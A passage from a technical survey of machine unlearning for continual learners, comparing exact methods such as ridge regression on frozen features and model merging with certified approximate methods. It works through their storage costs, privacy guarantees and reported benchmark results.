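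Schneider and colleagues note that a developer can't add this separation to a model that has already learned from its users. Vahedifar and colleagues' measurements suggest why. In the networks they trained without separate parts for each task, only 0.06% of the weights mattered for the data to be deleted but not for the data to be kept.

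## Which learners of constant size can forget exactly?

A learner can forget exactly without storing extra models if what it stores is a sum of separate contributions. Suppose each example $z$ contributes $s(z)$, and the learner keeps only the total over its training data $D$. To forget the examples in $D_f$, it subtracts their contributions:

$$\sum_{z\in D} s(z) - \sum_{z\in D_f} s(z) = \sum_{z\in D_r} s(z).$$

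The result is the total that the retained data alone would have produced. If the learner computes its model only from this total, the model also matches a retrained one. The total takes up the same amount of space regardless of the number of tasks.

This works only if no contribution depends on the other data. Ordinary network training doesn't meet this condition because each gradient step starts from weights that earlier examples have already changed. Giving each example its own place in memory doesn't help if the rest of the model still learns from all of them. Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Models Designed to Forget*, store a learned token for each training image and forget an image by deleting its token. But they train the tokens together with a shared network, so the image has also influenced that network's weights. They present the method as approximate, and its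 memory grows with the number of images.

### Ridge regression on frozen features

A frozen pretrained network with ridge regression on top does meet the condition. The network turns each input into a vector $f$ of $d$ features, and the learner keeps two sums over its examples:

$$S = \sum f f^\top, \qquad G = \sum f y^\top.$$

$S$ is a $d \times d$ matrix of feature products. $G$ holds the products of features and labels, where $y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With a penalty $\gamma$ on large weights, the linear model is

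$$W = (S + \gamma I)^{-1} G.$$

We can check the subtraction by hand with one feature and one numerical label. Take three examples with features 1, 2 and 3 and labels 1, 3 and 2, and let $\gamma = 1$. Then $S = 1 + 4 + 9 = 14$ and $G = 1 + 6 + 6 = 13$, so $W = 13/15$. To forget the second example, the learner subtracts 4 from $S$ and 6 from $G$, which gives $W = 7/11$. Training on only the other two examples also gives $W = 7/11$.

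A new task only adds to the same sums, so the order of the tasks doesn't matter. After ten tasks, the linear model is the same as joint training on all ten would give, so it has no catastrophic forgetting. The user doesn't have to mark tasks as revocable in advance, because the learner can subtract any task from the sums.

For $d = 2{,}048$, $S$ has about 4.2 million entries and takes up 33.6 megabytes at eight bytes per entry. With 100 classes, $G$ adds 1.6 megabytes. The total is about 35 megabytes, which is less than one copy of the 45-megabyte ResNet-18. Because $S$ is symmetric, the learner can store only half of it, which reduces the total to about 18 megabytes. The learner also needs one copy of the frozen network.

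The size isn't perfectly constant, since every new class adds a 16-kilobyte column to $G$. The learner has to delete that column when the user withdraws the class, because a column of zeros would show that the learner once had the class.

The number of features affects memory far more than the number of tasks, because doubling $d$ quadruples the size of $S$. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that an exact method can't use much less memory. They construct datasets that each encode a different symmetric matrix in $S$, along with $d$ special points. Deleting one of these points changes the linear model in a way that reveals one column of $(S+\gamma I)^{-1}$. The $d$ possible deletions together reveal the whole matrix, so the learner must have stored it. For 2,048 features, that is about 2.1 million numbers, while the linear model itself has only 20,480 weights if there are ten classes.

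### The deleted data have to come back

To subtract a task, the learner needs the task's share of $S$ and $G$. If the robot's owner still has the recordings of the treatment lessons, the robot can compute that share by running them through the frozen network again. It needs no recordings of any other lesson, which is a large improvement over retraining. The recordings work much like the tickets of Ghazi and colleagues.

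The owner must hand over the same recordings that the robot learned from. If the owner hands over only 90 of 100, the other ten stay in the sums, and if the owner includes one that the robot never learned from, the robot subtracts something that was never added. *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* assumes that every request is valid. Checking requests would require some record of the learner's examples, and that record would grow with the number of examples.

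If the recordings are gone, the robot must have saved the task's share in advance. For 2,048 features, this takes about 17 megabytes per revocable task, plus a little for $G$. For a task with fewer than about 2,000 examples, saving the features themselves takes less space, at 8 kilobytes per example. Either way, storage again grows with the number of revocable tasks, as it does with Liu and colleagues' copies. But 17 megabytes is less than 1% of the 2-gigabyte network in the earlier examples, so this may be the exact scheme that needs the least memory for a continual learner that keeps no old data and can work with frozen features.

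### Analytic Continual Unlearning

Tang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *ACU*, avoid solving for $W$ from scratch after each request. Their method, Analytic Continual Unlearning, stores $W$ and the inverse matrix $T = (S+\gamma I)^{-1}$. Let $F$ and $Y$ hold the features and labels of the examples to forget, with one row per example. The learner updates

$$T' = T + T F^\top (I - F T F^\top)^{-1} F T,$$

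$$W' = W + T' F^\top (F W - Y).$$

The term $FW - Y$ is the model's error on the deleted examples, so the model changes less when it forgets examples that it fits well. In the one-feature example, $T$ goes from 1/15 to 1/11 and $W$ from 13/15 to 7/11, as before. A similar formula with the signs reversed updates $T$ when the learner learns from new data, so the learner can alternate between learning and forgetting.

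With 2,048 features, forgetting one example this way takes roughly ten million multiplications, while solving again takes about 2.9 billion operations. The advantage disappears when a request covers many examples, because the learner has to invert a matrix with one row per deleted example. For a whole task with 10,000 examples, it is faster to subtract from $S$ and solve again.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Tang and colleagues trained a feature extractor on 10,000 images and the linear model on another 40,000, then deleted images in 5 or 25 requests. The weights, accuracy and membership attack results matched those of a retrained model to the two decimal places reported. On CIFAR-100, deleting 10,000 images took 12.7 seconds in total over 25 requests and 18.2 seconds over 50. NegGrad+, an approximate method that combines gradient ascent on the deleted data with training on the retained data,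 took 815 and 2,769 seconds respectively.

Tang and colleagues also say that their method is more than 10,000 times as fast as retraining, which takes 1.5 hours per request. That comparison is too generous, because the alternative to updating the linear model is refitting it, which takes less than 1.5 hours. Bhattacharjee and colleagues made the fairer comparison on 45,000 images with stored features. Subtracting and solving again was 52 to 70 times as fast as refitting, and updating a stored inverse was 158 to 193 times as fast.

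The linear model needn't lose much accuracy if the features are good. In the federated study, where 100 simulated clients held the data, ridge regression on features from a frozen vision network reached 98.0% on CIFAR-10 and 86.4% on CIFAR-100. Training a linear layer by gradient descent on the same features gave 97.4% and 85.7%. Both methods scored far higher than the networks that Liu and colleagues trained from scratch, mostly because the pretrained network had already learned from a large collection of other images.

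The guarantee doesn't cover that network. If it was trained on the deleted data, subtracting their share from $S$ and $G$ doesn't remove their influence on the network. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't remove anything the feature extractor has learned, and leave that to its provider. They kept the extractor's training images separate from the ones they later deleted, but a developer who downloads a pretrained network may not know what it was trained on. Because the features are frozen, the learner will also do badly on any task that needs distinctions the extractor doesn't make.

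### Features that no data have touched

Bhattacharjee and colleagues extend the guarantee to every weight by designing the features by hand. Their "written" network for CIFAR-10 starts with 544 fixed filters that detect edges and patches of colour. Pooling and a fixed random projection reduce the filters' outputs to 1,024 numbers, which ridge regression uses to classify the image. Even the constant that scales the features comes from images of random noise rather than training images.

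The guarantee is as strong as it could be, but the network isn't very accurate. It classified 49% of test images correctly after learning from 1,000 labelled images, and 66% after learning from 45,000. The same approach reached 98% on a frozen pretrained network. For now, a developer who wants exact deletion from every layer at constant size has to accept much lower accuracy.

The more widely useful part of this work deals with choices the learner makes based on data. A developer usually tries several values of $\gamma$ and keeps the one that does best on validation images. Deleting a few images could change which value does best, and then subtracting from the sums is no longer enough. Self-training, in which the model labels unlabelled images and learns from its own labels, involves thousands of such choices. If a deletion changes one label, it can change the model in the next round, and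 with it later labels.

A full rerun would be exact but slow, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculate how far a deletion moves the weights and, from that, a limit on how much any score can change. If an image's top class leads by more than that limit, its label can't change, so the learner rechecks only the other images. In 2,400 deletion requests on three image datasets, the results matched those of a full rerun up to rounding.

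These rechecks make storage grow with the data again. With 1,537 features, the sums and weights take up about 59 megabytes, but the learner also needs the features of every unlabelled image, which take up another 541 megabytes for 44,000 images. Choosing $\gamma$ by squared error rather than accuracy avoids this growth, because the learner can compute squared error from sums over the validation images. Self-training still needs the features of each unlabelled image.

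The stored limits on the scores also depend on the history of requests, so the learner's memory can differ from that of a retrained learner even though its model is the same. The learner therefore meets the definition of exact unlearning for the published model, but not the stricter reading of Ginart and colleagues.

A written network involves no random choices that depend on the data. The retained data determine the model completely, so the owner's reasons for a deletion don't matter, whereas they can with Liu and colleagues' copies.

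Building the features from randomly chosen training examples would bring that problem back. Suppose the features measure similarity to six examples drawn at random from a dataset of 60. A user sees which six were drawn and deletes six others. The learner keeps its original six because none of them was deleted. A retrained learner would draw six from the remaining 54, and on average only 0.67 of them would be among the original six.

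### Beyond a linear model

Sums can also support models that aren't linear. In *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics*, Tavory, Gade and colleagues (2026) first train a base model on a small random part of the data, typically 1% or less, and freeze it. They then divide the feature space into cells and store the sum and count of the base model's errors in each cell. The average error in each cell is used to correct the base model's predictions in that cell. If a cell holds errors of 2, 3 and 4, the correction is 3. After the user deletes the example with error 4, the correction becomes 2.5.

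Using several levels of cells makes the corrections finer. Each level must account for what earlier levels have already corrected, so the learner also counts how many examples fall into each pair of cells from different levels. These counts are also sums, and all the sums together take up at most 51 megabytes, even for ImageNet.

The frozen part doesn't support subtraction, so if a user deletes one of the examples that trained it, the operator must rebuild the whole system from the retained data. Tavory and colleagues trained this part on a random 0.5% of the data, so about one in 200 single-example deletions triggers a rebuild. Withdrawing a whole task of 1,000 examples would nearly always trigger one, because the chance that none of them are in the 0.5% is only about 0.7%. To avoid this, a continual learner would have to train the frozen part on public data or on tasks that will never be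 withdrawn.

The more accurate version of the method also uses all the inputs, without their labels, to determine the cells. On 11 of 15 datasets, it came within 2 percentage points of SISA, the sharded method of Bourtoule and colleagues. But the label is the only part of an example that it can forget exactly. The robot would forget what the owner said about the medicine but not what the medicine looked like. In both versions, cross-validation sets how strongly the corrections count. The exactness proof treats this setting as fixed, so it doesn't cover whether forgetting an example would change the setting, which is the kind of choice that Bhattacharjee and colleagues had to recheck.

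### Adding and subtracting whole networks

*Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* applies the same principle to all the layers that an operator fine-tunes. The operator starts from one pretrained model with weights $M_0$ and fine-tunes a separate copy for each task. The change in weights for task $t$ is $\tau_t = M_t - M_0$. The operator adds up all the changes, discards the copies and serves a model with the average change:

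$$\bar M = M_0 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tau_t.$$

Suppose a weight is 1.0 in $M_0$, and fine-tuning $M_0$ separately on three tasks moves it to 1.3, 0.9 and 1.4. The changes add up to 0.6, so the merged weight is 1.0 + 0.6/3 = 1.2. To forget the third task, the operator fine-tunes $M_0$ on that task again, obtains the same change of 0.4 and subtracts it from the sum. This leaves 0.2 over two tasks, so the merged weight becomes 1.0 + 0.2/2 = 1.1.

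Every copy starts from $M_0$, so the tasks are as isolated from one another as in Liu and colleagues' method. But here the operator can throw the copies away, because it can recreate any of them from the task's data.

Averaging many changes dilutes each one. On TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors, the paper treats each author as a task and measures the probability that the merged model assigns to the correct answers. With all 200 authors merged, that probability was about 11%, no better than the pretrained model's, so although the learner was small and could forget exactly, it had learned hardly anything.

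### Why some masks make deletion expensive

Researchers often recover the accuracy lost in merging models by storing a mask for each task, which selects the weights where the merged change suits that task. The TALL-masks method includes a weight in task $t$'s mask if the task's own change to that weight is large compared with the combined change from the other tasks.

Suppose tasks 1, 2 and 3 change a weight by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, and a task's mask includes the weight only if the task's own change is at least as large as the other tasks' changes combined. For task 1, the other changes add up to 0.6, so its mask excludes the weight. If the user deletes task 3, the other changes add up to only 0.2, and task 1's mask should now include the weight. The operator can't determine this without task 1's own change, which it has discarded, so it must fine-tune every remaining task again. With 500 tasks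 and 20 training steps each, one deletion takes 9,980 steps.

SIFT-Masks, the paper's own method, removes this dependence by choosing a random sign for every weight before any training. During fine-tuning on a task, it resets any weight that has moved against its sign to its starting value. The task's mask marks the weights that still differ from their starting values when fine-tuning ends. The mask depends only on the random signs and the task's own data, so deleting another task never changes it. Changes from different tasks also can't cancel out when summed, because every task that moves a weight moves it in the same direction.

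For models with 0.7 to 1.5 billion weights, the paper reports these scores before any deletion:

| Dataset | Pretrained model (%) | Plain merging (%) | TALL-masks (%) | SIFT-Masks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU (answer probability) | 11.1 | 11.1 | 50.3 | 95.7 |
| Sent140 (sentiment of tweets) | 73.4 | 78.3 | 82.5 | 83.8 |
| Reddit (topic of comments) | 46.2 | 61.1 | 74.8 | 78.7 |
| StackOverflow (topic of posts) | 48.8 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.2 |

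TALL-masks did better than SIFT-Masks in 3 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset in the paper's results, once by 8.5 points, although the paper says SIFT-Masks did best in all of them. Joint training on all the tasks was also more accurate than SIFT-Masks on StackOverflow, where the tasks are similar and training on one can improve accuracy on others.

In the largest test, the operator merged adapters instead of full networks, for 2,500 Reddit users:

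| Method | Accuracy (%) | Storage | Tasks to train again after one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters | 86 | 95 GB | 0 |
| SIFT-Masks | 82 | 3.01 GB | 1 |
| Joint training | 74 | 38 MB | 2,499 |
| TALL-masks | 73 | 3.01 GB | 2,499 |
| Plain merging | 59 | 38 MB | 1 |

SIFT-Masks scores 4 points lower than separate adapters but needs about a thirtieth of the storage. Separate adapters also have the advantage that deleting one requires neither training nor the task's data.

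The paper also reports that SIFT-Masks needs up to 250 times less computing than joint training. This figure is based on how many tasks the operator must retrain if users delete 500 tasks one at a time. Joint training repeats 499 tasks after the first request, 498 after the second and so on, about 125,000 in total, while merging repeats each task once. But in these experiments, joint training took at most 800 steps for all the tasks together, while training one task separately took 20. A deletion with SIFT-Masks therefore took at most 40 times fewer steps than with joint training, and the initial training on 500 tasks took at least 12 times as many.

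### Storage for 500 tasks

As in PALL, each mask takes up 1/32 as much space as the 32-bit weights, so a model of size $M$ and $T$ masks take up $M(1 + T/32)$. For a 4-gigabyte model and 500 tasks:

| What the operator stores | Storage |
|---|---|
| A separate copy for each task | 2 TB |
| The merged model and 500 masks | 66.5 GB |
| The merged model alone | 4 GB |

The formula leaves out the pretrained model, which the operator needs to recreate a task's change and to apply the masks. Unless the model is available elsewhere, storing it adds 4 gigabytes to the last two rows.

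Only plain merging has a constant size. Masks add 125 megabytes of storage per task, but the merged model was useful on TOFU only with them.

The paper says that exact unlearning is impossible if the data to be deleted are no longer available. Without the data, the operator would need to have stored the task's change in weights, which is as large as a copy of the network. A robot that discards its recordings would therefore save no memory by merging.

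### Rounding and repeatable training

Subtraction is exact in algebra but not always on a computer. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the representable numbers near 100 million are 8 apart. If a learner adds 100 million for one task and 3 for another, the computer rounds the total back to 100 million. When the user withdraws the first task, subtracting its 100 million leaves 0, while a learner that never saw that task would have stored 3.

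The federated study measured this effect by comparing ridge models built from many clients' sums with one trained centrally. With 32-bit sums, the weights differed by about 0.5% when the server solved for the model and by about 0.01% when it updated the inverse. With 64-bit sums, the difference was about one part in a billion. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similarly small difference after 1,000 consecutive deletions, and identical predictions on the test images.

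Such differences hardly matter for accuracy, but they make deletion inexact, and a bit-by-bit comparison could detect them. Using integers would avoid them. If the learner rounds each feature to a 16-bit integer before multiplying, a 64-bit integer can hold the sum for more than eight billion examples without any rounding, so the order of additions and subtractions makes no difference. For the merged network, 64-bit sums would double the storage from 4 to 8 gigabytes.

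Merging also requires that fine-tuning a task again give exactly the same weights as before. Otherwise the operator subtracts a slightly different change, and the difference stays in the model. As with X's replayed training runs, this depends on keeping the same random seeds, software and hardware. Ridge regression only has to compute the same features again, and can skip that if the learner saved them. An operator replacing its graphics processors would have to keep an old one for deletions, or fine-tune and merge every task again on the new ones.

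## How much storage does approximate forgetting save?

In certified approximate unlearning, a learner adds random noise to mask any remaining difference from a model retrained without the forgotten data. It can then merge all its tasks into one model, which should take far less storage than keeping a copy for each task.

Suppose the learner can prove that its weights after a deletion lie within a distance $\gamma$ of the retrained model's weights. It adds Gaussian noise to every weight, with standard deviation

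$$\sigma = \frac{\gamma\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

The noisy weights then satisfy the first section's inequality for $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the noise on each weight is about 4.8 times $\gamma$, and halving $\varepsilon$ doubles it. Because every weight gets noise, the total noise in a network with 420,000 weights moves the model about 3,100 times as far as the difference it hides. A learner that estimates the retrained model more closely needs less noise but usually has to store more.

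### Deleting with only the trained model

Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, study the deletion capacity of a learner that stores nothing besides its model. The deletion capacity is the largest number of examples that users can delete, even if they pick the most damaging ones, without raising the expected error more than $\alpha$ above the best possible.

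A learner can reach the limit by training with differential privacy, so that removing any $m$ examples barely changes the distribution of its model. It can then leave the model alone when a request arrives. Protecting $m$ examples takes about $m$ times as much noise as protecting one, and for convex losses this gives a capacity of roughly

$$m \approx \frac{n\,\varepsilon\,\alpha}{\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)}}$$

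for $n$ examples and $d$ weights, up to a constant factor. Huang and Canonne also construct a linear loss for which no learner without stored side information can do better.

If we ignore the constant, a million examples with $\varepsilon = 1$, $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$ give a capacity of about 270 examples for a model with 100 weights, 27 for 10,000 weights and 4 for 420,000. For strongly convex losses, $\sqrt{\alpha}$ replaces $\alpha$, so the capacity in this example is ten times as large. Even then, a large model could not forget a whole task this way, and it would contain the noise from the start, even if nobody ever asked for a deletion.

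Huang and Canonne cite an earlier proof that learners can handle strictly more deletions if they store statistics as side information. They point out that this information is itself a privacy risk, since an intruder could steal it.

### Waiting for a task to fade

*The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, by Hu and colleagues, certifies the deletion of whole tasks from a continual learner. The learner works in two stages at each time step. In the first, it trains on the new task by minimising

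$$\text{average loss on the new task} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|w - w_{t-1}\|^2,$$

where the penalty discourages it from moving far from its previous weights $w_{t-1}$. In the second, the user may withdraw any tasks learned so far. The learner corrects its internal model, publishes a copy with noise added, and later resumes training from the internal model, which has no noise.

The simplest version skips the correction. Training on new tasks gradually shrinks the effect of old ones, so the learner only calculates how large the remaining effect can be and adds enough noise to hide it. If the gradient of the loss never exceeds $L$, one task can shift the weights by at most $L/\lambda$. Each later task multiplies that shift by at most $\rho = \lambda/(\lambda + \mu)$, where $\mu$ is a lower limit on the curvature of the loss. A withdrawn task followed by $j$ retained ones therefore adds at most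 $(L/\lambda)\rho^j$ to $\gamma$.

With $\lambda = 1$ and $\mu = 0.25$, $\rho$ is 0.8. After ten more tasks, the noise has to cover 11% of the original trace, and after thirty, only about 0.1%. But if the user withdraws the newest task, the noise has to cover the whole trace. This works poorly for the robot's owner, who wants the treatment forgotten soon after recovery.

The fading also requires positive curvature. The theory allows $\mu$ to be negative, as it can be in neural networks, but $\rho$ is then greater than 1 and the bound grows with each task. With $\mu = -0.2$, it is nine times its initial size after ten tasks. The certificate still holds, but the oldest tasks become the hardest to hide.

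Raising the penalty strength $\lambda$ from 1 to 4 cuts the trace of a new task to a quarter, but the trace then fades by only 6% per task instead of 20%. After ten tasks, it is larger than it would be under the weaker penalty. Hu and colleagues conclude that the penalty that best protects old skills may not be best for deletion.

Hu and colleagues say this version adds almost no storage. The learner needs only a record of which tasks the user withdrew and when, and no old data. But the robot's internal model would still contain the treatment, because nothing has corrected it. Hu and colleagues also give an extended version that protects the internal model.

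### Calculating the correction from stored curvature

The more accurate version estimates the remaining trace and subtracts it. Suppose the treatment moved one weight from 2.0 to 2.6, and two more tasks followed, with curvatures of 0.5 and 1. If $\lambda = 1$, each later task multiplies the shift by $\lambda/(\text{curvature} + \lambda)$, which is 2/3 for the first and 1/2 for the second. Only 0.2 of the original 0.6 remains, so the learner subtracts that. For quadratic losses, this gives exactly the retrained weight. In a network, the curvature changes as the weights move, and the noise has to mask the resulting error.

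With many weights, the curvature becomes the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For each task, the learner stores an approximate Hessian and the change in weights that the task caused. The unlearner's formal definition includes all past datasets as inputs, but the correction formula uses only these stored quantities and the history of requests. The learner can therefore discard all its old data, including data it may later have to forget.

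The quantities stored for approximate forgetting can take more space than separate models. Hu and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into 30 tasks and trained three layers, with 419,684 weights in total, on top of a pretrained ResNet-18. A full Hessian would take about 700 gigabytes per task. A diagonal approximation has one number per weight, so together with the change in weights it takes about 3.4 megabytes per task. A separate copy of the three layers for each task would take 1.7 megabytes, and deleting it would forget the task exactly. Ridge regression on the same network's 512 features would also allow exact forgetting and would need at most about 1.5 megabytes per task.

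So this approximate method saves no storage over isolated copies. But it offers a single model in which tasks can build on one another, and it lets the user withdraw any task without having marked it as revocable.

The learner must also keep some information about tasks that the user has already withdrawn. When the user asks to delete a task learned before one that was already deleted, the formula uses the weight changes from the previously deleted tasks. A record of how the treatment lessons changed the robot's weights would therefore stay in memory. This doesn't violate the certificate, which covers only the published model, but the technician could read the record.

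Such out-of-order requests also make the correction less accurate. Hu and colleagues compared two schedules that deleted the same tasks. In one, every request covered only tasks learned since the previous request. In the other, some requests included older tasks, and the final error was about twice as large with Gauss–Newton, a more detailed approximation of the Hessian.

A hybrid version avoids both problems by discarding the stored information on earlier tasks after each deletion. It then relies on natural fading for those tasks. Its storage depends on the longest gap between deletions, so it saves the least when users rarely delete anything. The results for out-of-order requests were:

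| Method | Total time (s) | Peak graphics memory (MB) | Distance from retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 951 | 932 | 0 |
| Gauss–Newton | 269 | 5,679 | 0.0087 |
| Gauss–Newton, hybrid | 265 | 2,232 | 0.0463 |
| Diagonal Hessian | 284 | 1,130 | 0.0094 |
| Diagonal Hessian, hybrid | 278 | 1,114 | 0.0451 |
| Natural fading | 261 | 974 | 0.0835 |

The diagonal Hessian is nearly as accurate as Gauss–Newton and uses a fifth of the memory. Discarding its old information saves only 16 megabytes and makes the error almost five times as large, so it doesn't seem worthwhile.

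The noise depends on the proven bound on the error, which can be much larger than the error itself. In another test, the bound was 0.0227 for the diagonal Hessian, six times the measured error, and 0.0899 for natural fading, about twice the measured error. The Hessian methods stayed close to retraining in accuracy whether the noise matched the bound or the measured error. The accuracy of natural fading depended far more on which was used. An operator can't measure the error without the retrained model, so only the accuracy with noise matched to the bound is relevant in practice.

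The bound assumes that training stays in a limited region around the starting weights and reaches a minimum on every task, but real training often stops early. The operator must also know limits on the gradient and curvature for every task. Estimates from past tasks may be too low for the next one, in which case the certificate fails. The guarantee has so far been derived only for learners that use this simple penalty, not for replay or EWC.

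### Deletions in a stream

Some learners update their model after each example in a stream. *Online Learning and Unlearning* (Hu, Schölkopf and Sanyal, 2025) gives a certificate for this setting. Its passive method takes an ordinary gradient step for each example and adds noise only when a user deletes one. If each step multiplies the distance between any two models by at most $c$, and an example changed the model by at most $\Delta$, the trace it leaves after $\ell$ more steps is at most $c^{\ell}\Delta$. With $c = 0.82$, less than 2% of the trace remains after 20 steps. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, $c$ may be 1, in which case waiting doesn't reduce the noise needed.

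Here the learner keeps training from the noisy model, and the guarantee covers everything it outputs until the next deletion. A new guarantee then replaces it and also covers the earlier deletions. The guarantee uses Rényi divergence instead of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to measure the difference from the comparison model. That model is trained with an empty slot where the deleted example was, as in X's replay of training logs. The times at which examples arrive and are deleted are public.

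Besides its model, the learner needs only those times and the limits on each example's effect. Forgetting this way increases its regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best fixed model in hindsight. For strongly convex losses, the regret grows in proportion to $\log T + k^2 d$ after $T$ steps and $k$ deletions from a model with $d$ weights. Doubling the number of deletions can therefore quadruple the regret they add. An active version moves the model towards one fitted without the deleted example. This can reduce the noise, but it requires a second learning algorithm and more computation.

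### Cancelling documents with an old checkpoint

Developers of large language models usually save checkpoints anyway. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, use them for a method called Model State Arithmetic (MSA). The operator takes a checkpoint $\theta_0$ from before the unwanted documents entered training and fine-tunes it on those documents to get $\theta_1$. The difference estimates the documents' effect, and the operator subtracts it from the final model:

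$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{final}} - \alpha\,(\theta_1 - \theta_0).$$

If some retained data are available, the operator can add a similar term for a sample as large as the deleted set. Exact replay from a checkpoint requires all the later data. MSA needs far less, but its result is an estimate, because the model was in a different state from the checkpoint when it learned from the deleted documents.

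Rezaei and colleagues used OLMo-2-7B, an open model pretrained on about 4 trillion tokens (pieces of words), to test how old the checkpoint can be. They fine-tuned it on three benchmarks and then deleted 20 of the 200 invented authors in TOFU, false documents about real entities in RESTOR, or 4 of the 29 books in MUSE-Books.

| Checkpoint (tokens) | TOFU: answers match the ideal model (%) | TOFU: retained authors (%) | RESTOR: accuracy (%) | MUSE-Books: knowledge of retained books (%) |
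|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 billion | 31 | 64 | 45.7 | 51 |
| 2,207 billion | 40 | 85 | 46.2 | 45 |
| 3,691 billion | 44 | 85 | 47.3 | 63 |
| 3,859 billion | 45 | 83 | 47.6 | 59 |
| Just before fine-tuning | 42 | 82 | 47.8 | 65 |
| *No deletion* | 14 | 94 | 37.6 | 62 |
| *Ideal model, trained without the data* | 99 | 100 | 49.8 | 67 |

A checkpoint a few hundred billion tokens old works about as well as the latest one. With the oldest checkpoint, the model loses much of what it should keep about the TOFU authors and the retained books. One checkpoint could therefore work for many deletions, and storing it would take about 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion two-byte weights.

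MSA came closer to the ideal model on TOFU than the six other methods, but even its best version matched that model's answers less than half the time. The paper reports this score as 100% because it gives each method's score relative to the best one.

On MUSE-Books, the researchers also used a membership attack, which scores 1 if it always ranks deleted text above unseen text. The attack scored 0.45 on the ideal model and 0.04 after MSA with the 2,207-billion-token checkpoint. The paper counts 0.04 as a success because it is lower, but an attacker who reversed the ranking would be right 96% of the time. The model assigns the deleted books such low probability that an attacker can identify them. With the latest checkpoint, the score was 0.37, much closer to the ideal model's.

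### Sorting the weights by role

Vahedifar and colleagues call their method Learning with Unlearning (LwU). It keeps one network of fixed size and edits it when a request arrives. The learner scores every weight by how strongly it affects the loss on the data to delete and on a sample of the data to keep, and then treats the weights according to their role:

- It protects weights that matter only for the retained data.
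- It resets weights that matter only for the deleted data, and frees them for new tasks.
- It changes weights that matter for both so as to raise the loss on the deleted data, in a direction that leaves the loss on the retained sample unchanged to first order.
- It leaves the remaining weights free for new tasks.

Afterwards, it repairs the network on the retained sample, with the old network as a teacher.

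Between requests, the learner stores the network and a mask of protected weights, which take up about 46 megabytes for a ResNet-18, however many tasks it has learned. LwU has no replay buffer, but the user has to supply the deleted data and the retained sample. Forgetting depends heavily on the sample's size. In a sequence of CIFAR-10 tasks, accuracy on a deleted class was still 63% after deletion with a 1% sample, 25% with 5%, 6% with 10% and zero with 25%. Somebody has to store these examples, and a tenth of the CIFAR training images take up about 15 megabytes, a third as much as the network.

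Deletion took about 60 seconds on CIFAR-100, compared with 701 seconds for retraining, although other jobs were sharing the processor. The fastest alternative took about 8 seconds.

The privacy results vary widely. Vahedifar and colleagues tested each deleted example separately with an attack that uses 16 extra models to learn how to tell whether an example was in the training data. A score of 50 means guessing and 100 means perfect detection. After LwU deleted a CIFAR-10 class, the attack scored 53 on a ResNet-18 but 73 on a smaller network. On the smaller network, it identified 32% of the deleted images with a 1% false alarm rate.

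An average score can also understate leakage. When LwU deleted individual CIFAR-100 images from the smaller network, the attack scored only 55 but identified 16% of them at the same false-alarm rate. Across all the methods and datasets, a simpler attack, measured by its average success, underestimated the leakage in 149 of 162 cases.

LwU is weakest when the deleted data resemble the retained data. After LwU deleted one kind of image from a broader CIFAR-100 class, a ResNet-18 still recognised 74% of those images, compared with 24% for a retrained model. Few weights are used only for the deleted kind, so LwU has little to reset.

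### One model without a proof, or a proof with conditions

The case for approximation is strongest when a learner has many tasks that share skills, and when nobody knows in advance which ones users will withdraw. Several of these methods need only one model and a little extra storage. But they differ in what they promise:

| Method | Stored besides the model | Data needed for a deletion | Guarantee |
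|---|---|---|---|
| Private training | Nothing | None | $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, for a limited number of examples |
| Natural fading | History of requests | None | $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, for the published model |
| Diagonal Hessian | Two numbers per weight and task | None | $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, for the published model |
| Passive online learner | Arrival times and limits on each example's effect | None | Rényi bound on later outputs |
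| MSA | At least one old checkpoint | Deleted documents | None |
| LwU | One-bit mask | Deleted data and a retained sample | None |

The main objection to methods without a proof is that deleted material may still be recoverable. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* cites earlier work that recovered supposedly forgotten information from language models by training them a little further. In a similar test, LwU deleted a class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, which reduced accuracy on that class to zero. One pass over images of the class, mixed with retained images, brought accuracy back to 95%, while a retrained model stayed at zero. On CIFAR-100, both models stayed at zero, so the deleted class isn't always recoverable this way, but an operator can't tell in advance when it will be.

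A certificate rules out this kind of surprise, because further processing can't weaken it. Huang and Canonne prove this for learners without side information. Retraining the published model is a form of processing, so an attacker can't get around the limit that way.

How much protection the limit gives depends on $\varepsilon$. Suppose an attacker thinks it equally likely that the robot did or didn't learn the treatment, and $\delta$ is small enough to ignore. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attacker can be at most 52.5% sure after seeing the published weights. With $\varepsilon = 1$ the limit is 73%, and with $\varepsilon = 5$ it is 99.3%. Huang and Canonne note that deployed systems often use values well above 1. At that level, a certificate may give the robot's owner very little protection.

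## What does the storage cost mean for a system that runs for years?

An operator who promises exact deletion usually has to store something for every task that users may still withdraw. The storage needed over several years depends on how quickly users add such tasks and how long they can withdraw each one.

### When the number of copies levels off

Let $r$ be the number of revocable tasks that users add each day, and $t$ the average number of days before a user withdraws a task or makes it permanent. Once the service has run for longer than the longest of these periods, the average number of open tasks stays at

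$$q = r\,t.$$

If the service learns 200 tasks a day and keeps a copy for each one for 30 days, it holds 6,000 copies, however many years it runs. A full copy of a network with 7 billion two-byte weights takes up 14 gigabytes, so 6,000 copies take up 84 terabytes. If each copy is instead a 40-megabyte adapter, the total is 240 gigabytes.

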